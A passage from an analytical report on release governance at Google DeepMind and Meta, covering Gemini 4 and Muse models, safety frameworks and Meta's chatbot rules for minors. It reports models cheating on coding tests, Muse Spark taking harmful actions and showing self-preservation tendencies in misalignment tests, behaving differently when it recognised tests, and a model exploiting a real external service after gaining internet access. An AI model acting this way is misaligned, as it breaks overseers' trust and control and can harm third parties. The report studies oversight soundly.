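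A late launch is weak evidence that a lab has a safety officer who can block launches. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 labs have such an officer and 100 do not, and that 50 labs in each group launch late for ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose also that officers delay launches at 5 more labs in the first group. Of the 105 labs that launch late, 55 have an officer who can block a launch. Knowing only that a lab launched late therefore raises the chance that it has such an officer from 50% to 55/105, or 52%. The increase is small because commercial delays are common and safety vetoes are rare.

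The evidence about the delay of 3.5 Pro points away from a veto. Ten employees spoke to Bloomberg, and they talked about coding, though they had no obvious reason to hide a safety dispute. Their account could be incomplete, because few people at a company hear about an objection in a release review, and an executive who lost patience with a reviewer might well tell the wider staff that the model needed more work. But this is only a possibility, and one could say the same of every late product.

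A delay should count as evidence that someone has the authority to stop a model only when a document or a named witness identifies both a person who wanted to go ahead and another whose refusal stopped them. Anthropic's shutdown in June meets that test because the order had a date and an author, although the authority belonged to the US government and not to anyone inside the company. The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro doesn't meet it. Nor does an on-time release show that the reviewers are powerless, since they may have had nothing to object to.

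### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September, eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over as head of DeepMind. He described Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the first users were a select group of security specialists in Google's Fairwind Program. Developers, businesses and consumers did not yet have access. Google said that Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world.

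The specialists received Argon without its cyber guardrails, Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. A model that refuses to look for software weaknesses is of little use to people who find and repair them for a living. But this meant the first group had the more dangerous version, so the order of release was less cautious than it sounds. Safety depended on Google having chosen the specialists well and on the specialists not sharing their access. The public would get the model later, with the guardrails on.

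Google's account of the safety work followed on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post signed by Dragan and Popa (2026), neither of whom had signed the launch announcement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. If the report came out with the post, some defenders may have been using Argon for up to two weeks before outsiders could read about its tests. In 2025 the wait was much longer and the group of users much larger.

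Google assessed Argon's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities against both the CCL and the lower tracked capability level. It also checked whether the model had recognised the tests and deliberately done badly. An out-of-date score misled Carla in the invented lab, but a model that hides what it can do would mislead every reviewer, including those who receive their results directly from the testers.

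For cybersecurity, Google modelled the likely threats, measured Argon against the CCL, and tried to draw out the model's full ability so that weak prompting would not lead it to underestimate the model. Outside testers worked on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Google evidently thought Argon's hacking skills were dangerous in the wrong hands, because it put guardrails on the general version and vetted the people who could use the model without them. This does not by itself mean Argon had reached the cyber CCL, since a company can restrict a model that is still below the threshold.

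Besides training Argon and monitoring its use, Google runs checks while the model is answering. The report evaluates how much harmful material the misuse safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Google uses a separate set of measures, which it calls AI control, to detect harmful actions by the model itself.

In the report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some components of the research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Together, these findings suggest that Argon is below both of the framework's thresholds for AI research. If so, neither threshold requires Google's staff to ask the "appropriate governance function" before using Argon to automate parts of AI research. These are inferences from the framework's definitions, and they depend heavily on Google's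 own judgment of what counts as "significant" acceleration.

Under the framework, the formal ground for releasing Argon was either that it was found to have reached no threshold or that the governance function had accepted the remaining risk. The report's sections on safeguards, misuse and loss of control are organised by type of risk, and none of their headings mentions a release decision or a body that made one.

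### Two weeks from Carbon's announcement to its sale

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October in Kavukcuoglu's (2026) post *Gemini 4 Carbon*. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that members of the Fairwind Program, such as internet providers, would get it later that week. Google released the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The defenders in the Fairwind Program therefore had a head start of 10 to 13 days.

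*Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports both stages but gives no reason for the gap between them. Fairwind's purpose suggests one, since participants use the models to fix flaws in their own systems. Carbon set a record on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding weak points in complex software, and criminals might use it to find the same flaws that defenders do. A head start gives defenders time to repair them. Google may also have needed the time to build Carbon into its products or to find enough chips to run it. Any of these reasons could explain the gap even if nobody objected to an earlier date.

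Unlike the 3.5 Pro delay, a planned gap of this sort shows that Google can give a model to some outsiders while withholding it from paying customers for a fixed period. Google did so twice in six weeks. The dates are public, so this part of the procedure is "shown by a dated decision". It is still unknown who set the period and whether that person could have extended it if the defenders had reported something alarming on the ninth day.

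The products came with different conditions. In Search, Carbon is open only to subscribers aged 18 or over with a personal account, in supported countries and up to a daily limit. Businesses reach it through Gemini for Business and developers through a paid connection. Google reviews applications separately from models, and one would expect an application review to produce restrictions like the age limit. The daily limit could just as easily be a way to ration chips.

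Google called Carbon its "next frontier model", which made a full assessment compulsory. If Google had presented Carbon as an update to Argon, staff could have judged that no new assessment was necessary. The framework required Google to finish the assessment by the end of October, when the defenders got the model, rather than by 10 November.

Google said in its launch post that internal teams using Carbon in "live coding environments" had seen nearly 80% fewer misalignment alerts, according to Deutscher. Google included the figure to advertise the model, and it doesn't show how many alerts remained. It does show that Google's engineers were using Carbon for real work before the announcement, and that some system was monitoring the model and raising an alert when it misbehaved.

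In Nancy Leveson's terms, those alerts are feedback, which the framework does not guarantee during internal use. An alert might go to the engineer using the model, to a safety team or to a log that somebody reads at the end of the month. Google does not say who receives it or whether that person is authorized to take a control action, such as withdrawing the model from the team.

Google also reported in the post that Carbon tried to cheat on 0.4% of the problems in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and never succeeded. In another test, Carbon blocked every simulated prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads. These are good results on the kinds of failure a reviewer would ask about. But Google chose which results to include in the launch post, and a model that behaves well does not test the reviewers' authority.

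### Who is named at each step

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Gemini 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | A group separate from the developers; no names | Probably the responsibility team, for weapons risks (inferred) |
| Judging whether the model is at a CCL | "We" | "We", in the framework |
| Receiving the results | Responsibility and Safety Council | No body confirmed since August |
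| Approving the release | No body named for this model | Launch Review forum in general (stated in February); the framework has only a "governance function" |
| Choosing the label or the order of access | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Explaining the safety work | Google, in the card and the technical report | Dragan and Popa |
| Announcing the release | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu |

Google names individuals for the bottom two steps, which involve speaking to the public. For the steps above, it names at most a committee. Kavukcuoglu signed the launch post for 2.5 Pro as DeepMind's chief technology officer and the three for Gemini 4 as its head. Google says he now has the final say on major decisions, so he may well have approved the Gemini 4 releases as well as announced them. His signature doesn't establish that, because executives also sign launch posts for products that other people cleared.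 They would sign the same way whether a review body had approved the model, only advised, or never met.

Google could settle much of this with one sentence in its next safety report naming the body that approved the release and the date of approval. Such a statement about the Launch Review forum would raise its grade for the power to approve from "stated by the company" to "shown by a dated decision". Raising the grade for the power to refuse would still require an example of a model the forum had turned down.

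## Meta's written procedure and the release of Muse Spark

Meta's Chief AI Officer is responsible for approving its most dangerous models, a job Google leaves to an unnamed "governance function". Alexandr Wang, who had run the training-data company Scale AI, has been Chief AI Officer since June 2025. According to *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI that month for $14.3 billion, appointed Wang and formed Meta Superintelligence Labs under him. His task was to catch up with Google and OpenAI and then overtake them.

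Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, recounts what Wang and Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast about how the lab began. The lab grew out of a phone call between them, and Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Witman describes no manager between Wang and Zuckerberg. Meta does not state in its safety framework whom the Chief AI Officer reports to, so Wang's reporting line to Zuckerberg is graded "inferred", though the inference is safe.

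Wang therefore runs the lab that builds Meta's most capable models and also holds the office that approves them. Koray Kavukcuoglu has been in a similar position at Google DeepMind since August 2026. Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta wrote the arrangement into its framework.

### From a leadership team to two officers

Meta published its first policy, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), in February 2025. After a review of the remaining risk, "a leadership team" would approve a model or ask for more work on it. According to a footnote, "senior-level decision-makers" would make the final judgment on how much a model would help an attacker. Neither phrase specified which positions these people held.

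In April 2026 Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this policy and named two offices, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Both versions are based on threat scenarios, which are ways a catastrophe could happen, such as a small group with modest skills making a known biological weapon.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the risk level | "Senior-level decision-makers" | Both officers |
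| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | Either officer, or the Chief AI Officer, depending on the section |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of human control over AI |
| A model is "high" risk if | it gives significant help towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | its deployment could contribute substantially to a threat scenario |
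| Instruction for "high" | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| A model is "critical" if | it alone would make a threat scenario possible and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment | it meets the 2025 condition, or developing it further could contribute substantially to a threat scenario |
| Instruction for "critical" | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |

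Meta's written instructions changed more between 2025 and 2026 than the underlying rules did. Under the 2025 version, Meta could already release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. In the 2026 version, Meta still promises to develop a critical model further only if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". It concedes that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to work with the weights. Under either version, Meta would in practice have to pause development of a critical model for a while.

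Still, in 2026 Meta dropped its promise to stop developing a critical-risk model if nothing could reduce the risk, and promised only to apply the listed measures. The old wording required work to stop until somebody made the case for restarting it. Work may now continue if a condition is met, so somebody has to notice when it is not met and say so while the training run continues.

Meta also loosened its limits on internal access. The 2025 version restricted access to a critical-risk model to "a small number of experts" and access to a high-risk model to a core research team. In the 2026 version, Meta promises "heightened access controls" but doesn't specify how many people may have access.

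The new version is stricter in other ways. It covers loss of control and treats development itself as a possible source of catastrophe. Meta also promises to assess regularly whether its own use of a model could cause a catastrophe, and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

Meta still cited version 2 in July 2026. Its assessment of a new model in October used the same risk levels, which suggests version 2 was still in force. Meta has promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

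### From the first estimate to the decision

The procedure begins before there is a model to test. Staff write down what they expect the new model to do, how they plan to deploy it and how much computing power it will need. They then choose existing models to compare it with, which Meta calls the reference class. They also hold workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to look for new threat scenarios.

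Testers next examine a version of the model without safeguards to find out how dangerous it would be if every safeguard failed. Meta withholds some of the tests from the teams that train the model so that they cannot train it to pass them. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign the model one of the three risk levels. That level determines which measures Meta must take before it can consider the model for deployment.

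Meta publishes the numbers it uses to judge cyberattack risk, which Google no longer does. Testers start with simple hacking puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, it counts as "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back that deployment until the model has faced harder tests. In one of these, the model must break into a company-sized network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

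The first test is more sensitive than its 75% threshold makes it sound, because one success in ten attempts is enough. If every puzzle in a category were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 13% chance on each attempt would reach the threshold, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. The hold then takes effect without anyone having to argue for it. This is the closest thing to an automatic stop in either company's framework, though it lasts only until the harder tests are finished.

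Staff then build safeguards and test them against the kinds of attackers the deployment would attract. These are users with clever prompts in the case of a chatbot, and also people who retrain the model to remove its refusals if anyone can download its weights. The research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other departments "as needed".

In the last step, an officer decides whether to ask for more tests or information, require more safeguards or improvements, or approve the model. Meta does not list refusal as an option. An officer who thought a model should never be released would presumably have to keep requiring improvements until the model's supporters gave up.

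A model can reach people with less scrutiny in two ways. First, Meta may try a model on a limited percentage of its users before a full release. If the model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area, staff must make a preliminary assessment before the trial, but Meta does not say who approves it. Second, if Meta modifies a model in a way it considers "non-material", it presumes the new version has the old risk level, even if the change made the model more capable in a dangerous area. In the invented lab, six more weeks of training made Carla's test result worthless, and at Meta somebody would have to decide whether that training was a material change.

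### One officer supervises the other

The framework is inconsistent about who may approve a deployment. Its section on decisions gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk, but its section on accountability requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer" and has the director carry out the process leading up to that approval.

The two passages may be compatible. The Chief AI Officer may delegate routine releases to the director and count as having approved them, or a drafter may have written "or" by mistake, though "and" would also have been wrong. On every reading, the Chief AI Officer's approval is enough without the director's.

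The director has a firmer position when the two assign the risk level, because Meta joined them with "and" in that step. On a strict reading, if the director refused to call a model moderate, it would have no assigned level, so Meta could not determine which measures it had to take before deployment. This is the closest the framework comes to giving the director a power to block. Meta does not explain what happens if the two disagree.

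But the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power. That promise is useful, though it also gives the officer control over the budget of someone who may need to contradict them. If the director insisted on a risk level that the officer opposed, the officer could probably appoint someone else.

Meta's director is responsible for the risk assessments and should therefore hear bad news early, but has no sure way of acting on it. Carla was in nearly the opposite position, because she had a veto but her test result was out of date.

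Complaints would follow a similar route. Meta wrote in April 2026 that it was developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished, with protection against retaliation. All reports would go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer had released a model in breach of the framework would therefore reach him. The governance function would receive it too, so he could not simply suppress it. Anonymity may not help much if only a few people knew enough to write the complaint.

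### If the Chief AI Officer wants a release

Suppose Wang wants to release a model and the director thinks its safeguards are too weak. They have already agreed that the model is high risk, so the director has lost the best chance to delay the release. Wang can approve the deployment alone, though the director could appeal to four others.

| Who | Role in the framework | Could they block the release? | Evidence grade |
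|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide risk review | Mandatory for new launches; checks that risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | Possibly, if its reviewers can refuse a senior officer | Role stated by the company; power to refuse unknown |
| Internal governance function | Periodically reviews risk management; oversees product teams' compliance; receives complaints | Probably not directly, but it could warn others | Role stated by the company; access to the board unknown |
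| Board of directors | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | Yes, by instructing management, if it found out in time | Oversight stated by the company; power over a release inferred |
| Chief executive | Not mentioned in the accountability section | Yes, as Wang's superior | Inferred |

The company-wide risk review is the most promising of these on paper. It is compulsory and takes place before launch, and its reviewers must verify that the safeguards are in place. But Meta designed it for launches of every kind. Its reviewers may know a lot about privacy but very little about whether a model can help someone grow a virus, in which case they would rely on the assessment that Wang had just approved. Meta does not say who runs the review or who settles an appeal against it.

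Meta describes this arrangement as a "Lines of Defense" model. In the usual form of that model, the people who run a business manage its risks, a separate risk department checks their work, and auditors check both. The director has "Risk" in the title but reports to the head of the lab, and so seems to belong to the first group. The risk review and the governance function would make up the second group, though only the risk review has a stated role before each launch.

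The board could intervene, but it gets most of its information from management, and Zuckerberg controls enough votes to replace the directors. Zuckerberg is therefore the only person who could certainly stop a release that Wang wanted. If Wang refused to approve a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, releasing it anyway would breach the framework, but Zuckerberg could replace Wang with someone who would approve it.

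There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement. A single officer who understands the technology can decide quickly, and nobody can later attribute the decision to a committee. If a Muse model helped someone carry out an attack, a court or a journalist would know whose approval to ask about, whereas at Google they would first have to find out what the "governance function" was. An independent reviewer might also block harmless models, because the reviewer would lose nothing from a delay.

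These are good reasons to have a single approver, but they don't explain why nobody else's objection counts. Meta could keep Wang as the approver and still send disagreements with the director to the board, or allow only the board to remove the director. The employee who runs Meta's privacy programme already has the second protection.

### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as the first step on a "scaling ladder". Fortune (2026) explained that Meta has to validate each generation before training a larger one. That gives Meta a natural moment to stop between models, though the ladder is meant to check that more computing power still produces better models.

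Meta announced the new safety framework on the same day. Its staff must have been testing Muse Spark while colleagues were finishing the rules for judging it. The people who wrote the rules could have known roughly how the model would score, though they did not necessarily write the rules to fit it.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. In its framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. The year before, the public waited 84 days for Google's full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

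| Risk | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

The weapons result was the most serious. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta gave a "high" rating because it could not rule out that an unprotected version would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over time. In one set of biological tests, the protected system refused 98.0% of requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

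Meta did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help a well-resourced group create a new kind of biological weapon, although it thought the risk might be similar. It considered this scenario less relevant to a chatbot inside its own apps and postponed the full assessment until a future deployment called for it. Meta does not say who decided that this was acceptable.

Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, a standard test, on the first attempt. With ten attempts, it very probably reached the 75% threshold in at least one category, so its rating would have depended on the harder tests. It solved none of ten scenarios in one of those tests, CyScenarioBench.

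The results on the model's own conduct were more mixed. In the Agentic Misalignment test, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta observed tendencies towards self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued, and judged that they remained "within acceptable thresholds". A chatbot with few tools has little opportunity to act on such tendencies, which is a fair reason to release Muse Spark as a chatbot. But Meta does not say what result would have been unacceptable, so an outsider cannot tell how close the model came to failing.

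Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta then found that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. Meta also admitted that a model sufficiently capable of deception could make a whole set of evaluations look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. The two officers rely on those tests to understand the model.

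### Who approved it

Meta identifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the "key decision-makers" on Muse Spark's risk levels, but does not name the people in those positions. Wang was Chief AI Officer at the time. The report lists Summer Yue as its contact but gives no job title, so it does not identify Yue as the director.

Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff also took part in the review. It ended with what Meta calls "alignment on deployment scope" (meaning agreement), confirmation that the safeguards met legal and policy requirements, and a sign-off on the risk levels. Meta does not say whether any of these departments could have withheld agreement, or whether any tried.

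The two officers' power to set risk levels is the first well-documented link below the board in either company's chain of authority. Meta's framework describes this power, and a dated report shows the officers using it on a particular model. All of this evidence comes from Meta, but the company would have had little reason to invent it, since it identifies who is to blame if the rating was wrong.

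The approval is less certain. Meta says in the governance section that the officers settled the risk levels, but does not say who then approved the launch. Under the framework that must have been Wang, or the director with his consent, so the grade is "inferred". Zuckerberg's part in the decision is unknown. No document records his approval, though it is hard to believe that Meta launched the first product of such an expensive lab without asking him.

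Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before any of this was final. It did so after preliminary assessments and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. Adding safeguards before the full results were in was sensible. But the officers' final assessment then decided how widely Meta would offer a model that some members of the public already had.

Meta's documents have improved, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on areas such as risk assessment and governance, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. A company can earn a better grade by publishing a good report, even if no one at the company could have stopped the model the report describes.

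### The officers disappear from the reports

Meta released several more Muse models between June and October. In its June and July reports, Meta said less and less about who had decided on each release, while the models became more capable and reached more people.

| Date of report, 2026 | Model | High risk before safeguards | Who could use it | Officers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Muse Spark | Chemical and biological | Users of Meta AI | Both, as deciding the risk levels |
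| 3 June | Muse Spark Contemplating | Chemical and biological | Users of Meta AI | Both, as examples of those overseeing the process |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Chemical and biological; cyber not ruled out | Users of Meta AI and outside developers | Neither, in the governance section |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Chemical and biological not ruled out | Developers and subscribers to Muse Code | Unknown |

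Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of the model that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Testers ran only the evaluations they thought longer reasoning would affect. They relied mostly on the April results for hacking, arguing that a chat window lacks the tools an attacker would need. The report refers to oversight by "key decision-makers such as" the two officers, wording that is vaguer than April's but still names them.

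The governance section of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published five weeks later, mentions only "oversight and decision-making processes". Muse Spark 1.1 was the more consequential release. It solved 92.9% of Cybench on the first attempt, up from 65.4%, and for the first time Meta could not rule out a "high" rating for cyberattacks. Meta also opened the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools.

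Meta promises in its framework that these reports will describe the governance process that recommended a model for deployment, but the July governance section states only that there was one. Meta may just have been shortening a section that readers could look up in the April report, and nothing suggests that the officers had lost their role. Their role was firmly established in April, but for the later models it has to be inferred from older evidence.

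Meta reports that the model's rate of harmful actions in the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. It does not say that anyone had required this improvement before allowing developers to build agents with the model. Such a requirement would be a good example of a safety condition.

The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page lists an incident, dated 5 August, in a cybersecurity evaluation that Meta ran with the testing company Irregular. Because of a mistake in setting up the test environment, a Meta model reportedly got access to the internet and exploited a weakness in another company's real service.

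Meta's framework requires the company to update a model's report promptly if circumstances such as a "major incident" change the risk assessment. Meta would have to decide whether this incident was major. One could argue that it was, since the model had broken into a real system, or that the fault lay with the people who left the connection open. The framework does not specifically assign that decision to anyone, but the director is responsible for the reports and would be the natural person to make it.

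Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October, and a model card came with the launch. Developers could use Muse Wonder the same day, and subscribers to Meta's programming product got the larger version, Muse Wonder Full. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder would reach the high-risk level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with safeguards in place. Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon".

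Outsiders probably got the main conclusions from the card on time, which is better than the 20-day silence after Muse Spark. But as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, customers had the model before the full evidence was public.

### Behemoth, Avocado and closed weights

Meta had held back a large model before Wang arrived. In April 2025 it announced Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, which was still being trained. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough over earlier models. When Muse Spark came out a year later, Fortune still described the smaller Llama 4 Maverick as Meta's previous model, so Behemoth had evidently not been released.

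The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had also delayed the release of Muse Spark, codenamed Avocado inside the company, because it trailed rivals' models in internal tests. The reasons given for both delays concern performance. Like the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, these delays are not evidence of a veto.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Wang and other leaders of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's largest model, whose weights the company had planned to publish, and building a closed model instead. According to the newspaper, such a change would need Zuckerberg's approval, which suggests that Wang could propose dropping the model but Zuckerberg would decide. This is still "reported by others", but it fits the rest of the evidence.

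Meta then moved away from publishing weights and did not publish those of Muse Spark. In the 2025 framework, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". In the corresponding passage of the 2026 framework, Meta still praises openness, but it omits that statement of intent and requires any sharing of weights to be "consistent with the processes" in the framework.

PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*, a machine-written summary of a single source, attributes that decision to the risk of chemical and biological misuse. The summary is poor evidence of Meta's motive, but the safety report makes that motive plausible. Meta reduced Muse Spark's risk from high with refusals, misuse detection and long-term monitoring. Someone with a copy of the weights could train the refusals away, and Meta could not monitor a model on someone else's computers.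 Meta's testers did not examine what would happen if an attacker retrained the model, because they assumed that no user would have the weights. Publishing the weights would have required a new assessment, which Muse Spark might well have failed.

Safety cannot be the whole explanation, though, if the lab's leaders were already discussing a closed model in July 2025. That was nine months before Muse Spark's release, when no one could have known how it would score on tests of biological knowledge. A company that spends this much on a model also has a commercial reason not to give it to competitors.

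Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed, and the model runs on computers that Meta controls. If the director found a dangerous flaw in it after release, Wang or Zuckerberg could switch it off, which they could not do with the published Llama models.

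## Meta's chatbot rules for minors, as internal documents show them

Mark Zuckerberg's part in approving Muse Spark is unknown, but there is better evidence about an earlier product, the AI companions that Meta released in early 2024. These chatbots have their own personas, and users can treat them as friends or romantic partners. Meta's staff argued about how the companions should behave with children, and a lawsuit later made some of their emails and messages public.

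### What the written rules allowed

In August 2025 Reuters published an investigation of a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which was more than 200 pages long, defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's AI products. Global News carried the investigation as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which quotes a rule that let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could also comment on a child's attractiveness, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other rules let a chatbot make false statements about living people if it added that the statements were untrue.

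According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Because these reviewers had agreed, nobody needed to overrule them. They may have missed a few bad examples in a very long text, or they may have known that Meta's leaders wanted looser rules and gone along with them, and their approval alone doesn't show which.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies already prohibited sexualised content about children, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had asked about, and declined to provide the updated document.

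In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages and that some played underage characters. The passages could have been included by mistake in a document of that length, but Meta had about four months after the article to find them itself and removed them only when a reporter asked about them.

Meta then changed its chatbots to stop them from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, as The Decoder reported in *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026 it blocked teenagers worldwide from using its AI characters until a new version was ready, but let them keep using its main AI assistant, according to the news site Communicate.

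The January decision shows that Meta can withdraw an AI product from a whole group of users, though the company has not said who ordered the withdrawal. Meta withdrew the characters but not the underlying model. It acted after months of bad publicity and shortly before a trial, so the decision is weak evidence of whether an employee's objection alone could have achieved the same result.

### How the records became public

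Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Meta's chatbot companions came out after he sued. Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025) reports that Torrez could still request records about them because he was still collecting documents from Meta, a stage that had ended in the large California cases against social media companies. Meta argued that it could not feasibly produce the chatbot records. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

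A court filing that quoted the records became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial began. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the filing.

Employees wrote these messages to each other during the argument, so they had no reason to describe an ideal procedure. But the state's lawyers chose the extracts, and some of the names are redacted. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so his views appear only in other people's accounts. The public waited almost two years to learn about decisions from early 2024, and might never have learned of them if Torrez had sued a year earlier and finished collecting documents before the companions came out.

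### What staff warned and what Zuckerberg reportedly decided

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic companions under 18, writing that he did not think it "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such companions because they sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, feared more broadly that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted the products to be known for that.

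The filing attributes several positions to Zuckerberg, on evidence of uneven quality:

| Date, 2024 | Subject | Position in the quoted document | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Sexually explicit conversations with minors | Zuckerberg wanted to block them for at least younger teenagers | An unnamed employee relaying his view |
| February | Adults using underage companions for romance | Zuckerberg wanted to block this | The same employee |
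| 20 February | Adults' conversations about sex | Zuckerberg wanted to allow "racier" ones and to be "less restrictive than proposed" | A summary of a meeting |
| March | Parental controls | Zuckerberg had rejected them | Messages between two employees |
| March | Romance chatbots open to minors | Staff were working on them; no decision attributed to Zuckerberg | The same messages |

The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its integrity staff's recommendations and refused to impose reasonable guardrails. The quoted documents support only part of this. Zuckerberg reportedly sided with Sinha and Davis on the issue they raised, adults creating underage companions.

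The allegation is strongest on parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". This is an employee's account of what the AI group's managers said about Zuckerberg. He may have made the decision, or the managers may have used his name to end the argument. Either way, they expected his name to settle it, and the quoted messages don't mention anyone the staff could have appealed to.

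Stone replied that the attorney general was "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even the selected extracts clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage AIs for romance.

This is a fair answer to the claim that Zuckerberg opposed every safeguard. It also confirms that he personally gave directions on detailed rules for the chatbots, which matters more for tracing authority. A company spokesman has described him doing so, and the documents date it to February 2024, so the link between Zuckerberg and the chatbot rules is firm. His rejection of parental controls is still only "reported by others", and Stone's published reply does not address it.

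Zuckerberg's reported instructions did not prevent the behaviour that the Wall Street Journal found more than a year later. They may have been too narrow, since a rule against "explicit" conversations could still allow "romantic or sensual" ones. His staff may have failed to carry them out, or any restrictions they built may not have worked. In Nancy Leveson's terms, the instructions were a control action, but Zuckerberg also needed feedback on what the chatbots were doing with teenagers. It is not public whether anyone gave him that information before the newspaper published it.

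### What the court found

The New Mexico court heard the case in two phases. In March 2026 a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in all. The jurors had to count the people under 18 who would not have used the platform if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. Their verdict was about what Meta told the public and did not settle who had made the chatbot rules.

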